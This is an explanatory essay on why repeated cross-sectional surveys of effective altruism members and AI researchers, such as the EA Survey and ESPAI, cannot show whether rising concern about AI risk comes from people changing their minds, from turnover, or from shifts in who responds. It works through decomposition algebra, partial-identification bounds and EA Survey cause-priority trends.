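# What repeated cross-sectional surveys of AI safety and effective altruism communities cannot identify

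## The surveys and the ways their averages can move

The EA Survey is a recurring questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Since 2015 its organisers have asked respondents how much priority various causes should get. The average rating for AI risks, the dangers from advanced artificial intelligence, has risen ever since the organisers added that cause. In 2024 it tied with global health and poverty for the highest average rating.

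The organisers publish an average for each wave, taken over whoever answered, so readers cannot tell from the rise in average concern about AI between 2018 and 2024 how any one member's views changed. Someone who belonged to the movement in both years may have grown more worried, but may also have held the same view throughout, or even become less worried, while other people joined and left. Surveys of AI researchers have the same limitation.

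### The communities and who surveys them

Effective altruism (EA) goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that many adherents have since gone to work at the leading AI companies. A lot of them joined because of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems under human control and in line with human values.

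The two communities overlap, but many people belong to only one. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that AI safety now has its own recruitment programmes and that many people join out of concern about AI and "not because of EA". On this account, AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement. This is an insider's impression, not based on a count. If it is roughly right, a survey of AI safety people today reaches a group that entered the field by different routes than the group of ten years ago did.

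Neither community keeps a membership roll, so surveyors have to decide whom to approach and how. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey (Moss and Schmiess). It circulates an open link through newsletters, local groups and the movement's online forum, and anyone who feels involved in EA can answer. The survey was originally yearly, but the latest waves took place in 2020, 2022 and 2024. According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, around 1,850 people answered the 2024 questions about causes. Journalists use the results to describe the whole movement. Nolan and Forlini, for instance, cite the 2024 wave when they call EA 68.8% male, with an average age of 32.4. Those figures describe only the people who answered, and nobody knows exactly how respondents differ from the people who did not answer.

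AI Impacts, a research group, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which invites AI researchers in general, few of whom specialise in safety. Katja Grace has led four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team writes individually to every author it can contact from a set of leading AI conferences and journals. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of that wave, which was the largest survey of its kind up to then. AI Impacts had not yet published the results of the 2024 wave when it posted the FAQ in October 2025.

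The remaining source is occasional one-off polls of alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, or of people the pollster considers leaders in AI safety. In February 2026, for example, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled their invitees and published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Each of these polls runs only once, so anyone looking for a trend has to compare it with a different poll of different people.

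### Four routes to the same average

The EA Survey and ESPAI are repeated cross-sectional surveys. In this type of survey, the organisers question a fresh sample in each round, called a wave, and do not link a person's answers from one wave to the next.

Suppose the firm has six employees, and the card asks them to rate the vegetarian menu from 1 to 5. In the first spring they give it 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, an average of 3. A year later the average is 3.5. The manager hopes this means the new cook has won people over. Here are four possible explanations for the rise.

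| Between the two springs | Ratings on the second set of cards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Three employees come to like the menu more, by one point each | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 |
| The two employees who gave it a 2 take jobs elsewhere | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 |
| Two new employees arrive and both give it a 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.5 |
| The two employees who gave it a 2 still eat there but ignore the card | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 |

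The first row is the only one in which anybody changed their mind. A within-person change is the difference between one person's answers at two waves. For example, an employee who answered 2 last spring and 3 this spring has a within-person change of one point.

The second and third rows show turnover, which is change in who belongs to the community. The two employees who took jobs elsewhere are leavers, present only at the first wave, and the two new employees are entrants, present only at the second. Everyone present at both waves is a stayer, whether or not they filled in a card. In EA, a person who stops taking part after a few years of meetings is a leaver, and a student who discovers the movement at university is an entrant.

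In the last row, the staff and their opinions are the same, but the response composition has changed. Response composition means which members of the community answer a given wave, as distinct from who belongs to it. The cards in this row match those in the second row exactly, so the manager cannot tell from them whether the two critics have left the firm or just stopped responding. In a real survey, the number of replies doesn't help much either, because it also depends on how widely the organisers publicised the questionnaire and how many reminders they sent.

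Some groups were less likely than others to answer AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts looked up details of people who had not responded and found that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at about 84%. Compared with other respondents, those who had studied in Asia expected advanced AI sooner and tended to rate the danger higher, while women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to respond, and mentions that a handful of people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. It judges these effects to be small, partly because women made up only about a tenth of the people invited and there are few safety researchers.

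Uneven response across groups distorts a trend mainly when the unevenness changes between waves. If the same groups hold back to the same degree at every wave, and differ from everyone else by the same amount, each average is off by a similar margin and most of the error cancels when a reader compares two waves. If a group answers more readily at one wave than at the next, the average moves and the movement looks like a change in opinion. Organisers can cause this unintentionally. AI Impacts has experimented over the years with how much it pays respondents and with other details of its approach to raise the response rate, which is sensible for any single wave but could also alter the mix of people who reply. In the 2024 EA Survey, highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher than less engaged ones did, so a wave that happened to reach more highly engaged people would show more concern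 about AI.

An average can also move for other reasons. Organisers can reword a question, though AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical throughout. They can also change the sampling frame, which is the list or channel through which they invite people. AI Impacts did this in 2023, when it went from two publication venues to six. Some movement is also due to chance, because the surveys get only a few hundred or a few thousand replies.

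If the employees had signed their cards, the manager could have matched each person's second card to the first, which would have settled most of the uncertainty. The matched cards would have made the survey a panel, in which the organisers question the same people at two or more waves and link their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale of technological importance that puts electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) completed both waves. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the matched participants, 74% stayed within one point of their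 earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Without linking each person's answers, the institute could not have seen that some participants lowered their forecasts while the average rose.

Some people have answered the EA Survey or ESPAI more than once. Rethink Priorities has matched some of its respondents across waves, and AI Impacts presumes that some researchers remember taking an earlier ESPAI. The published trends compare the average or median of everyone who answered one wave with that of everyone who answered the next, without using such links. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* aptly calls the survey "an annual snapshot".

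People often report these trends in language that suggests individual researchers changed their forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, the median date by which researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) moved from 2060 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents this as a "13-year shift". The median did shift by 13 years, but the two medians come from different sets of people, so the shift doesn't show that a typical researcher's forecast changed. The report lists selection effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys because such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. That leaves open whether the mix of respondents changed between the two waves.

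### Why the route matters

A charity that wants to know which projects EA members would support this year needs the current average and can ignore how it came about. The reason for a change in the average matters when someone treats the trend as evidence about AI, reasoning that well-informed people are growing more worried, so perhaps there is more to worry about.

That inference is strongest when the rise comes from stayers, people who already knew the main arguments and were, say, mildly concerned. They then revised upwards after meeting a new argument or watching a new system do something they had thought was years away. They could have been following their friends or the fashion, so the revision is far from proof. Still, one would expect informed people to revise upwards more often if the danger is real than if it is not, so their change of mind is some evidence that it is real.

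The average can also rise because unworried members leave. Suppose 200 people join a discussion group and hear the case for AI risk. Half are convinced, and the other half lose interest and stop coming over the next two years. A survey would find 50% of members worried at the start and 100% at the end, though nobody had changed their mind. The case persuaded only half the people who heard it, but the second survey misses the 100 who were unconvinced. Someone who knew only the two percentages might therefore conclude that the case had become overwhelming.

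Turnover is not the same as bias, since people sometimes join or leave communities for good reasons. A student who reads about AI risk, finds the argument sound and signs up for a safety fellowship will appear in the next wave as an entrant, although the argument did change their mind before any survey reached them. If many of the newcomers whom Olvera describes are like this, a rise that comes entirely from entrants could reflect a good deal of honest persuasion. It could equally reflect recruitment programmes that have become better at finding people who were already worried.

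People who leave can have good reasons too. Someone might conclude after long thought that malaria nets do more good than AI research, take a job at a health charity and lose touch with EA. Their departure would still raise the movement's average rating for AI risks.

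## What two unlinked snapshots can and cannot determine

Algebra can split any change in a community's average into parts that come from stayers, entrants and leavers. The split involves eight numbers, and two waves of a repeated cross-sectional survey supply only two of them. To keep the algebra simple, we assume for now that everyone in the community at each wave answers the survey, so that differences in who responds play no role.

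### Splitting a change in the average

Call the community's average at the first wave M1 and its average at the second wave M2. Everyone present at the first wave will turn out to be either a stayer or a leaver. If the stayers average S1 at that wave, the leavers average L, and leavers make up a share x of the members, then

M1 = (1 − x)S1 + xL = S1 − x(S1 − L)

Everyone present at the second wave is either a stayer or an entrant. If the stayers now average S2, the entrants average N, and entrants make up a share e of the members, then

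M2 = (1 − e)S2 + eN = S2 + e(N − S2)

Subtracting M1 from M2 gives

M2 − M1 = (S2 − S1) + e(N − S2) + x(S1 − L)

The stayers' term, S2 − S1, is their average within-person change. The entry term, e(N − S2), is positive if entrants score higher than stayers. The exit term, x(S1 − L), is positive if leavers scored lower than stayers did. In the version of the vegetarian menu example where the two employees who gave the menu a 2 found other jobs, a third of the firm's staff left. The stayers had averaged 3.5 and the leavers 2, so the exit term is 1/3 × (3.5 − 2) = 0.5, which accounts for the whole rise.

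Economists use the same identity to study industries. An industry's productivity can grow because existing firms improve, because productive firms open or because unproductive firms close. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) applied this split to Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when productivity rose by 40% to 50%. Its data followed each firm over time, which made it possible to compute every term. Two average ratings from the EA Survey aren't enough to compute any of the terms.

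Older methods divide up the same total by comparing survivors, entrants and leavers with a single benchmark, such as the industry's average in the first period. Melitz and Polanec object that this overstates entrants' contribution when the industry's productivity is growing. If all firms are equally productive and improve at the same pace, a new firm that matches the others will still beat the old average and so get credit for growth it did not cause. They therefore compare entrants with survivors in the second period, and leavers with survivors in the first. This has another advantage for a survey, because the stayers' term is then the average change in the stayers' answers.

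The split is arithmetic and does not identify causes. If enthusiastic newcomers persuade long-standing members to adopt their views, the change appears in the stayers' term, even though it would not have happened without the newcomers.

The identity works for averages and percentages, such as the share of researchers whose date for high-level machine intelligence falls before 2050, but not for medians, such as ESPAI's median date. The median of a mixed group is not a weighted average of its parts' medians.

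### Three communities with the same two averages

Suppose a community has 100 members at each of two survey waves, and all of them answer yes or no when asked whether AI should be the movement's top priority. At the first wave 40 say yes, and at the second 60 do. Here are three histories that fit these results.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who leave and make way for others | 0 | 50 | 50 |
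| Stayers' support, first wave | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Stayers' support, second wave | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Leavers' support, first wave | – | 30% | 30% |
| Entrants' support, second wave | – | 70% | 80% |
| Stayers' term, in points | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| Entry term | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Exit term | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Change in the community's average | +20 | +20 | +20 |

In World A, nobody joins or leaves, and a net 20 people change their minds in favour. In World B, nobody changes their mind. The 40 original supporters are 25 stayers and 15 people who later leave, and the 60 later supporters are the same 25 stayers plus 35 entrants. In World C, the number of supporters among the stayers falls from 25 to 20, while 40 of the 50 entrants arrive in favour.

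It would be correct in World A, but wrong in World B, to conclude from the rise from 40% to 60% that members were being persuaded. In World C, the stayers, who had the longest time to think about the question, became less supportive on balance. Measuring everyone against the first-wave average would attribute −5 points of the change to them instead of −10, but their own support fell by ten points under either convention.

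A quantity is identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, fix its value. Here the data are the same in all three worlds but the stayers' change differs, so the data do not identify that change. Data that cannot fix a quantity may still confine it to a range, which is called partial identification. The economist Charles Manski made this point in a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), and said that researchers tend to treat identification as a yes-or-no matter. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) defines the range as the set of values that could have generated the same data under the researcher's assumptions.

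### How much turnover it takes

Suppose we know that 50 of the 100 members left and 50 others replaced them, but not the views of those who left or joined. How could the views of the 50 who stayed have changed?

The first wave had 40 supporters. Anywhere from none to all of them could have been stayers, so support among stayers was between 0% and 80%. The second wave had 60 supporters but only 50 entrants, so at least 10 supporters must have been stayers, and all 50 stayers could have been supporters. Support among stayers was therefore between 20% and 100%. Their net change could be anywhere from a fall of 60 points (from 80% to 20%) to a rise of 100 points (from 0% to 100%).

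The same reasoning works for other amounts of turnover:

| Members who leave and make way for others | Possible change in stayers' support, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | +20 |
| 10 | +11 to +33 |
| 20 | 0 to +50 |
| 30 | −14 to +71 |
| 40 | −33 to +100 |
| 50 | −60 to +100 |
| 60 | −100 to +100 |

For a community of constant size and a measure that runs from 0 to 1, write t for the share of members who leave, which is also the share who are new. If t is smaller than the observed rise, the smallest possible change among stayers is

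(M2 − M1 − t) / (1 − t)

and this is above zero. Once t reaches the size of the rise, a change of zero fits the data too, and beyond that point a fall does as well. So the average guarantees the direction of the stayers' change only if turnover is smaller than the observed shift. To see why, let 20 opponents leave and 20 supporters arrive. The average rises by 20 points, and no stayer has changed an answer.

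Turnover accumulates, so this condition is harder to meet when waves are further apart. If a tenth of a community's members left every year, about 47% of those present at the start would be gone after six years, the time between the 2018 and 2024 figures for EA.

New members can raise support for the cause even if nobody leaves or changes their mind. If 40 of the original 100 members support it and 50 more supporters join, support rises from 40% to 60% (90 of 150 members).

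For ratings from 1 to 5, as in the firm's menu survey, dividing the shift by 4, the length of the scale, gives the lowest turnover that could produce it alone. A rise from 3.2 to 3.6 is a tenth of the scale, so 10% turnover could produce all of it, but only if every leaver had given the lowest rating and every entrant gave the highest, which is far-fetched. With higher turnover, smaller and more plausible differences are enough. If 40% of members leave and the same number join, the whole 0.4-point rise could come from leavers who rated the cause half a point below the stayers and entrants who rate it half a point above them.

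Manski recommends starting with the range that the data alone allow, then adding assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it. In the example with half the members replaced, the stayers' change could initially be anywhere from −60 to +100 points. If entrants are at least as favourable as stayers at the second wave, and leavers were no more favourable than stayers at the first, the entry and exit terms cannot be negative. The stayers' change then cannot exceed the observed 20 points, and the range shrinks to between −60 and +20. If entrants and leavers each have the same average as stayers in the same wave, both terms are zero and the stayers' change is exactly +20.

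Reading a 20-point rise as a 20-point change of mind requires that last assumption, or that the two turnover terms happen to cancel. The assumption is a strong one for a movement that people join and leave partly because of their views on its causes. The milder assumption, that turnover pushes the average up, fits Olvera's impression that many newcomers come because of AI, but it could also be wrong. Highly engaged EAs rated AI risks higher than others did in 2024, so if newcomers are mostly less engaged, they may hold the average down, and stayers' views may have shifted by more than the average did. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

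### Net change can conceal gross change

Even in World A, where membership never changes, the two averages do not determine how many people changed their minds. They give only the net change, which is the movement of the average, here equivalent to 20 people. Gross change counts everyone who moved in either direction.

If support for a cause among the same 100 people rises from 40 to 60, at least 20 people must have switched sides. That minimum occurs when 20 opponents become supporters and nobody else changes. The maximum is 100, when all 40 original supporters become opponents and all 60 original opponents become supporters. Any even number in between is also possible, because each additional supporter who becomes an opponent must be offset by an additional opponent who becomes a supporter.

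Pelzer, Eisinga and Franses describe this problem in *Ecological Panel Inference from Repeated Cross Sections* (2004). In a closed population, which nobody enters or leaves, the totals at each date limit how many people can have changed their answers, but usually leave a wide range. The range is narrower when large majorities give the same answer at both dates. If support rises from 70% to 80% in a closed community of 100, at least 50 people must have been supporters both times, so between 10 and 50 people changed their answers. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) derives such limits for consumers' choices.

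In real populations, gross change can be much larger than net change. *Estimating transition probabilities from a time series of independent cross sections* (Pelzer, Eisinga and Franses, 2001) used a panel of about 2,300 Dutch women of working age. The share in employment barely changed between 1986 and 1987, rising from 40.0% to 40.6%. Yet 7.6% of the women without a job in 1986 had one a year later, and 10.9% of those with a job had stopped working, so roughly one woman in eleven changed status.

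For AI, the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how settled opinion is. Support grows by 20 whether 20 people became convinced and nobody wavered or 60 became convinced and 40 gave up the view, but in the second case the community might well swing back.

### From members to respondents

So far every member has answered. To bring response composition into the algebra, write R for the respondents' average, Q for the non-respondents' average and r for the share of members who respond. The community's average is M = rR + (1 − r)Q, so the gap between the published figure and the true one is

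R − M = (1 − r)(R − Q)

The gap between the published average and the community's true average is, like the entry and exit terms, a share multiplied by a difference between two groups. The change in the published average equals the sum of the identity's three terms plus the change in this gap, so the gap distorts the trend only if it changes between waves.

Suppose a community has 1,000 members, of whom 400 support a cause and 600 oppose it, and nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind between two survey waves. In the first wave, 20% of each group responds, giving 80 supporters among 200 replies, or 40%. In the second, 36% of supporters and 16% of opponents respond, giving 144 supporters among 240 replies, or 60%. The organiser sees more replies and a 20-point rise in support, although support in the community is still 40%.

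In a well-documented case from election polling, a mid-September 2012 Pew Research poll had Barack Obama leading Mitt Romney by 51% to 42%. After Obama did badly in the first presidential debate, Pew's next poll had them level at 46%. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, notes that the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama four years earlier had also dropped, from 47% to 42%. Either the debate had changed people's memories as well as their voting intentions, or fewer Obama supporters had agreed to be interviewed. Because Pew interviewed different people each time, comparing the two polls could not show which explanation was right.

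More than 83,000 people in a panel polled through the Xbox gaming service had taken part at least once before the debate. After adjustment for age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support appeared to fall by six points in four days. Adjusting also for the party, ideology and past vote that panellists had reported on joining reduced the fall to between two and three points. About 3% of people switched their support in the weeks around the debate, and most of them did not switch directly from one candidate to the other.

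YouGov's *We think that weighting to past vote is important* reports similar swings in willingness to respond during the 2016 campaign. After the release of a damaging recording of Donald Trump, his supporters were 4% less likely than Hillary Clinton's to take part in a poll. After the FBI announced a new step in its investigation of Clinton's emails, her supporters were 3% less likely than his to take part.

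These are voters in a heated campaign, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI researchers or EA members, but the mechanism could. An alarming AI release shortly before a wave might make worried people keener to fill in a questionnaire about AI. The 2012 study also suggests that adjusting for age and gender would not be enough to remove the effect, since the people who stopped responding differed politically from the rest of their age group. Pollsters can check their samples against the previous election's results, but EA has no equivalent record of how many members were worried about AI in a given year.

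### Why more replies do not help

Getting more people to answer a survey reduces sampling error, which comes from chance differences in who ends up in the sample. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, a figure of 40% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. With 100,000, the margin is about 0.3 points.

All 100 members answer in Worlds A, B and C, so there is no sampling error, yet the three histories produce the same two averages. Manski separates sampling error from identification problems by asking what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. Whatever would still be unknown is an identification problem, and more replies of the same kind cannot solve it. The range of −60 to +100 points for the stayers is an identification problem. To narrow it, an organiser would need different information, such as which respondents were present at the earlier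 wave and what they said then.

Selective response poses a similar problem. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), Manski calculates limits on a population's average when data on some of its members are missing. He gets the lower limit by assigning every missing person the lowest possible value, and the upper limit by assigning them all the highest. About 14% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If 60% of participants gave a particular answer, these limits would put the share among everyone contacted between 8% and 94%. Inviting ten times as many researchers would not narrow the limits unless the response rate also rose.

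The true figure is probably much closer to 60% than to either limit, and AI Impacts' checks on who didn't respond give some reason to think so. But that confidence comes from knowledge about non-respondents, not from the number of replies.

A large sample can make matters worse by making people too confident. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng studies survey reports of support for Trump in the 2016 US election, where people's willingness to report was very slightly related to how they voted. Meng calculates that, with this defect, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual formula, applied to the 2.3 million, would give a tiny margin of error around a figure that could be off by several points.

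### What the snapshots do identify

If organisers ask a random sample of the community the same question in the same way in each wave, the average answer is a sound estimate of the community's average at that date, and the difference between two waves is a sound estimate of the net change. The same is true of the distribution of answers. For instance, organisers could establish that the share of members who give AI risks the lowest rating had halved, but not whether those members had changed their minds or left the community.

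For these purposes, fresh samples have an advantage over a panel. People who drop out of a panel may differ from those who remain. A panel recruited in 2018 would also exclude everyone who joined the movement later, unless its organisers kept adding people. Pelzer and colleagues point out that repeated cross-sections avoid both problems, since each new sample is drawn from the population as it is at the time.

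The EA Survey recruits through an open link and ESPAI had a 14% response rate in 2023, so neither has a random sample. Even estimating the net change therefore requires assuming that response was selective in about the same way at each wave. Interpreting that change as people changing their minds also requires an assumption about everyone who joined or left.

### Models that fill in the missing answers

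Economists often want to know how individuals changed but have only unlinked samples, so they have developed models for this case. In *The Econometrics of Data Combination*, Ridder and Moffitt (2007) class this as a problem of combining samples, since no single sample contains both a person's earlier and later answers.

Moffitt's own approach, from the early 1990s, begins with an accounting equation for a closed population. Let u be the share of opponents who become supporters between two waves, and v the share of supporters who become opponents. Then

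M2 = u(1 − M1) + (1 − v)M1

If support rises from 40% to 60%, a third of opponents could have converted while no supporters defected, or half of opponents could have converted while a quarter of supporters defected. The conversion and defection rates are two unknowns in one equation, so the modeller has to add an assumption.

A simple assumption is that u and v are the same for everybody and stay the same over time. A third wave then supplies a second equation. If support reaches 70% at the third wave, the only solution is that 40% of opponents convert and 10% of supporters defect between each wave and the next. Because the surveys never followed individuals, the precision of this answer comes entirely from the assumption of constant rates.

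Pelzer and colleagues tested that assumption on the Dutch employment data. They treated ten years of the panel as if different women had been surveyed each year, fitted the model, and compared its estimates with what the women actually did. The model estimated that 44.5% entered employment each year and 48.0% left it, while the real rates ranged from about 8% to 13% for entering and about 7% to 11% for leaving. The model produced a plausible overall employment rate with several times too much movement in both directions.

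Moffitt's fuller version lets the rates depend on personal characteristics such as age, education and number of children. The modeller works out each person's characteristics at earlier waves and uses them to estimate that person's likely earlier answers. Pelzer and colleagues argue that this version can give valid estimates of individual transitions and is no more magical than other statistical modelling. It requires the modeller to know the past values of the characteristics or make special allowance for unknown ones. The effect of each characteristic must be constant over time or change in a simple pattern. A person's next answer may depend on their current answer but not on earlier ones. The characteristics in the model must also account for differences in how likely people are to switch, unless the modeller adds assumptions about unmeasured characteristics.

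Verbeek and Vella's *Estimating Dynamic Models from Repeated Cross-Sections* (2000) reviewed methods of this kind and proposed one with weaker requirements, but warned that even those are "not trivially satisfied in applied work".

A model could estimate what a 2024 respondent would have answered in 2018 from the answers of similar people surveyed that year. This would be particularly difficult for AI surveys. Age and education are easy to reconstruct, but they probably do little to predict who changes their mind about AI risk. How engaged someone was in 2018, or what they had read by then, would be more useful but is much harder to reconstruct. People also join and leave the population between surveys. For someone who discovered EA in 2022, the estimate would describe the views of people of similar age and education who were already members in 2018.

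Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate an event's effect. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) examines methods that compare how the averages of an affected and an unaffected group change over time. With repeated cross-sections, these methods commonly assume that every wave samples the same population. One of the paper's examples is earlier research on whether Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999, reduced spending on recorded music. Early internet users were younger, richer and better educated than those who came online later. Average spending on music among internet users could fall simply because the newcomers had never been willing to pay much for it, and a researcher who ignored this would attribute too much of the decline to Napster.

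Sant'Anna and Xu offer an estimator that allows for such shifts, with some loss of precision, and a test for whether the shifts matter. Both compare people with the same recorded characteristics, and both need an unaffected comparison group whose average changed by as much as the affected group's would have if it had also been unaffected. It is hard to think of such a group for a question like how AI progress has changed the views of people who work on AI.

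The economist Angus Deaton proposed another approach in 1985, which follows groups instead of individuals. The researcher sorts respondents by something that never changes, such as year of birth, and tracks each group's average from wave to wave. Verbeek (2007), in *Pseudo panels and repeated cross-sections*, explains that when a model uses these groups to stand in for fixed differences between individuals, the groups' circumstances must also change differently over time. This is hard to check because sampling error alone can make group averages appear to move differently.

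The method also assumes that each group in the population contains the same people throughout. This is roughly true of Dutch women born in 1950, apart from deaths and migration, but much less true of EA members born in 1995, because people can join or leave EA at any age. Grouping members by the year they joined would keep later entrants out of the comparison, but people who had left would still be missing.

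## The EA Survey: changes in which causes members favour

Rethink Priorities wants both casual followers and committed members of the movement to answer the EA Survey. The invitation to the most recent wave, *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), was open to anyone engaged with the community "however loosely" and included a link for respondents to share.

### Recruiting without a membership list

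Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* classifies the survey as a non-probability sample. In a probability sample, organisers draw names at random from a list, so they know each person's chance of selection and can correct for groups that answer less often. The EA Survey depends on people happening to see the link and respondents recruiting one another. The team also cannot correct the results by weighting the answers, because there is no census of effective altruists to match.

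Surveying the general public is an impractical way to find people engaged with EA. When Rethink Priorities surveyed a representative sample of about 6,000 Americans for another purpose, at most one to three of them seemed to have any real engagement with EA. At that rate, finding 1,000 engaged people would take between two and six million interviews.

The survey team has rough evidence on who responds. About 19% of Giving What We Can's members took part in 2018. Informal polls and comparisons with other data suggest higher rates in more involved groups: 39% in the Oxford offices of several EA-linked organisations, 40% among users of the movement's forum and 43% among members of local groups. The published averages therefore probably describe committed members better than people who give to a recommended charity and occasionally read an article.

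The number of respondents each channel brings in varies between waves. According to the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, the movement's main newsletter brought in 1,228 of that year's roughly 3,500 respondents, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, brought in 223. In 2022 the total was about the same, but 216 people came from the newsletter and 743 from 80,000 Hours. The survey team attributes much of this change to timing, since many people read several of these outlets and click on whichever link they see first. Still, different links can attract different people. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that men made up 83% of those who came through an email to past participants, but only 59% of those who came through a link shared by another respondent.

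The first survey, in 2014, asked about causes with a two-way choice. The surveys in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024 used the five-point ratings. About 600 people also answered a supplementary survey in December 2023 and January 2024, which asked different questions about causes. In early 2025 the team planned another interim survey for that year and a full one for 2026. David Moss, who leads Rethink Priorities' survey work, had posted no results from either by late January 2026 and was still citing the 2024 data in recent comments. The 2024 survey, whose cause results came out in December 2025, appears to be the latest with published ratings.

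### The ratings since 2015

Respondents rate the priority each cause should get as 1 (no resources), 2 (some resources), 3 (significant resources), 4 (near-top priority) or 5 (top priority). They can give several causes a 5, and in 2019, 278 of the 1,687 people who gave at least one 5 gave more than one.

The question is about how EA should divide its effort, which is slightly different from how dangerous AI is. A member who is as worried as ever might lower their rating of AI safety if they thought it was now getting enough money from elsewhere.

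In 2015, global health and poverty was well ahead of every other cause. Ratings for most other causes then rose, and most peaked in 2020. Ratings diverged after that, and only those for AI risks and animal welfare have risen since 2022. Biosecurity's rating slipped between 2022 and 2024, while climate change and mental health fell to their lowest average ratings on record.

In 2024, 35% of respondents rated AI risks a top priority (5), and 30% gave global health and poverty that rating. About 70% rated each cause 4 or 5. Animal welfare got more top ratings than biosecurity (21% against 15%) but had a lower average because more people also rated it 3 or below. Similarly, in 2019 more people gave a 5 to climate change than to AI, but AI had the higher average. The reported "top cause" can therefore change with the choice of summary measure, even if respondents' answers stay the same.

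### Who or what changed?

The manager in the vegetarian menu example had four possible explanations for a better average, and all four are available here.

Members may have come to see AI as more important. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 42% of respondents recalled changing their preferred cause since joining, most often away from global poverty.

New members may have arrived already concerned about AI, and readers of Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* (2024), the report on the 2022 wave, suggested possible reasons. One wrote that 80,000 Hours had pushed careers in AI safety and that AI jobs increasingly dominated its job board. Another pointed out that most of the money for building the movement went to longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future and usually includes reducing AI risk. The survey team replied that the link between funding and influence inside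 EA is unclear, partly because prominent EAs can sway opinion whatever their budgets. Even if the link were firm, the money could have attracted newcomers already worried about AI or persuaded existing members.

People who cared more about other causes may have left. *EA Survey 2018 Series How long do EAs stay in EA* gives estimates from about 16% to 74% for the share of members who remain after four or five years. Even the highest estimate implies that about a quarter leave. In the extreme case, turnover of only 10% could produce a 0.4-point rise without anyone changing their mind.

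Finally, different members may have answered. Around 3,000 people rated each cause in 2022 and around 1,850 did in 2024, a fall of almost 40%. Suppose, for illustration, that the share calling AI a top priority rose from 30% (900 people) to 35% (about 650 people). This could happen without anyone changing their mind if 72% of AI's supporters and 57% of everyone else from 2022 answered again, and no one new did.

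The organisers have also changed the survey in ways that could affect who finishes it. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022) describes a substantially shorter questionnaire in which 2020 participants could reuse some of their earlier answers. The growth in survey referrals from 80,000 Hours may matter too. In the 2019 data, people who had got involved in EA through 80,000 Hours had about 1.9 times the odds of giving AI a higher rating, after Rethink Priorities adjusted for other characteristics. These people probably overlap with those who reach the survey through an 80,000 Hours link, though the two groups are not the same.

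In 2019, climate change received more top-priority ratings than AI, reversing the previous year's order. Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey, wrote that without panel data it could not tell whether the survey had reached too many or too few of some groups, whether veteran members had changed their preferences, or whether EA had recruited more people who prioritised climate change. *EA Survey 2020* gave a similar warning about the whole trend since 2015, with the example of members focused on present-day problems dropping out while longtermists joined.

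Summaries of the results can easily lose these warnings. In a summary of the 2024 wave, Ballan writes that tracking priorities helps to separate short-term reactions from "deeper shifts in worldview", which readers could easily take to mean changes in members' own views.

### Testing one explanation: engagement

Since 2019 respondents have also rated their engagement with EA on a five-level scale. The team counts the top two levels as highly engaged, and the description of the highest mentions leading an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation. Highly engaged respondents made up 44% of the total in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. They rate AI risks higher than others do, so their growing share alone would have raised AI's average rating.

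Write h1 and h2 for the share of highly engaged respondents at two waves, H1 and H2 for their average rating, and B1 and B2 for everyone else's. The change in the published average is then

M2 − M1 = (h2 − h1)(H2 − B2) + h1(H2 − H1) + (1 − h1)(B2 − B1)

The first term is the effect of the changed mix of respondents, and the other two are the changes within each group. Between 2019 and 2022, h rose by 0.11. If highly engaged respondents rated AI half a point higher than the rest did, the changed mix added 0.11 × 0.5, or about 0.06 points. A gap of a full point would have added 0.11, which is still small on a scale from 1 to 5.

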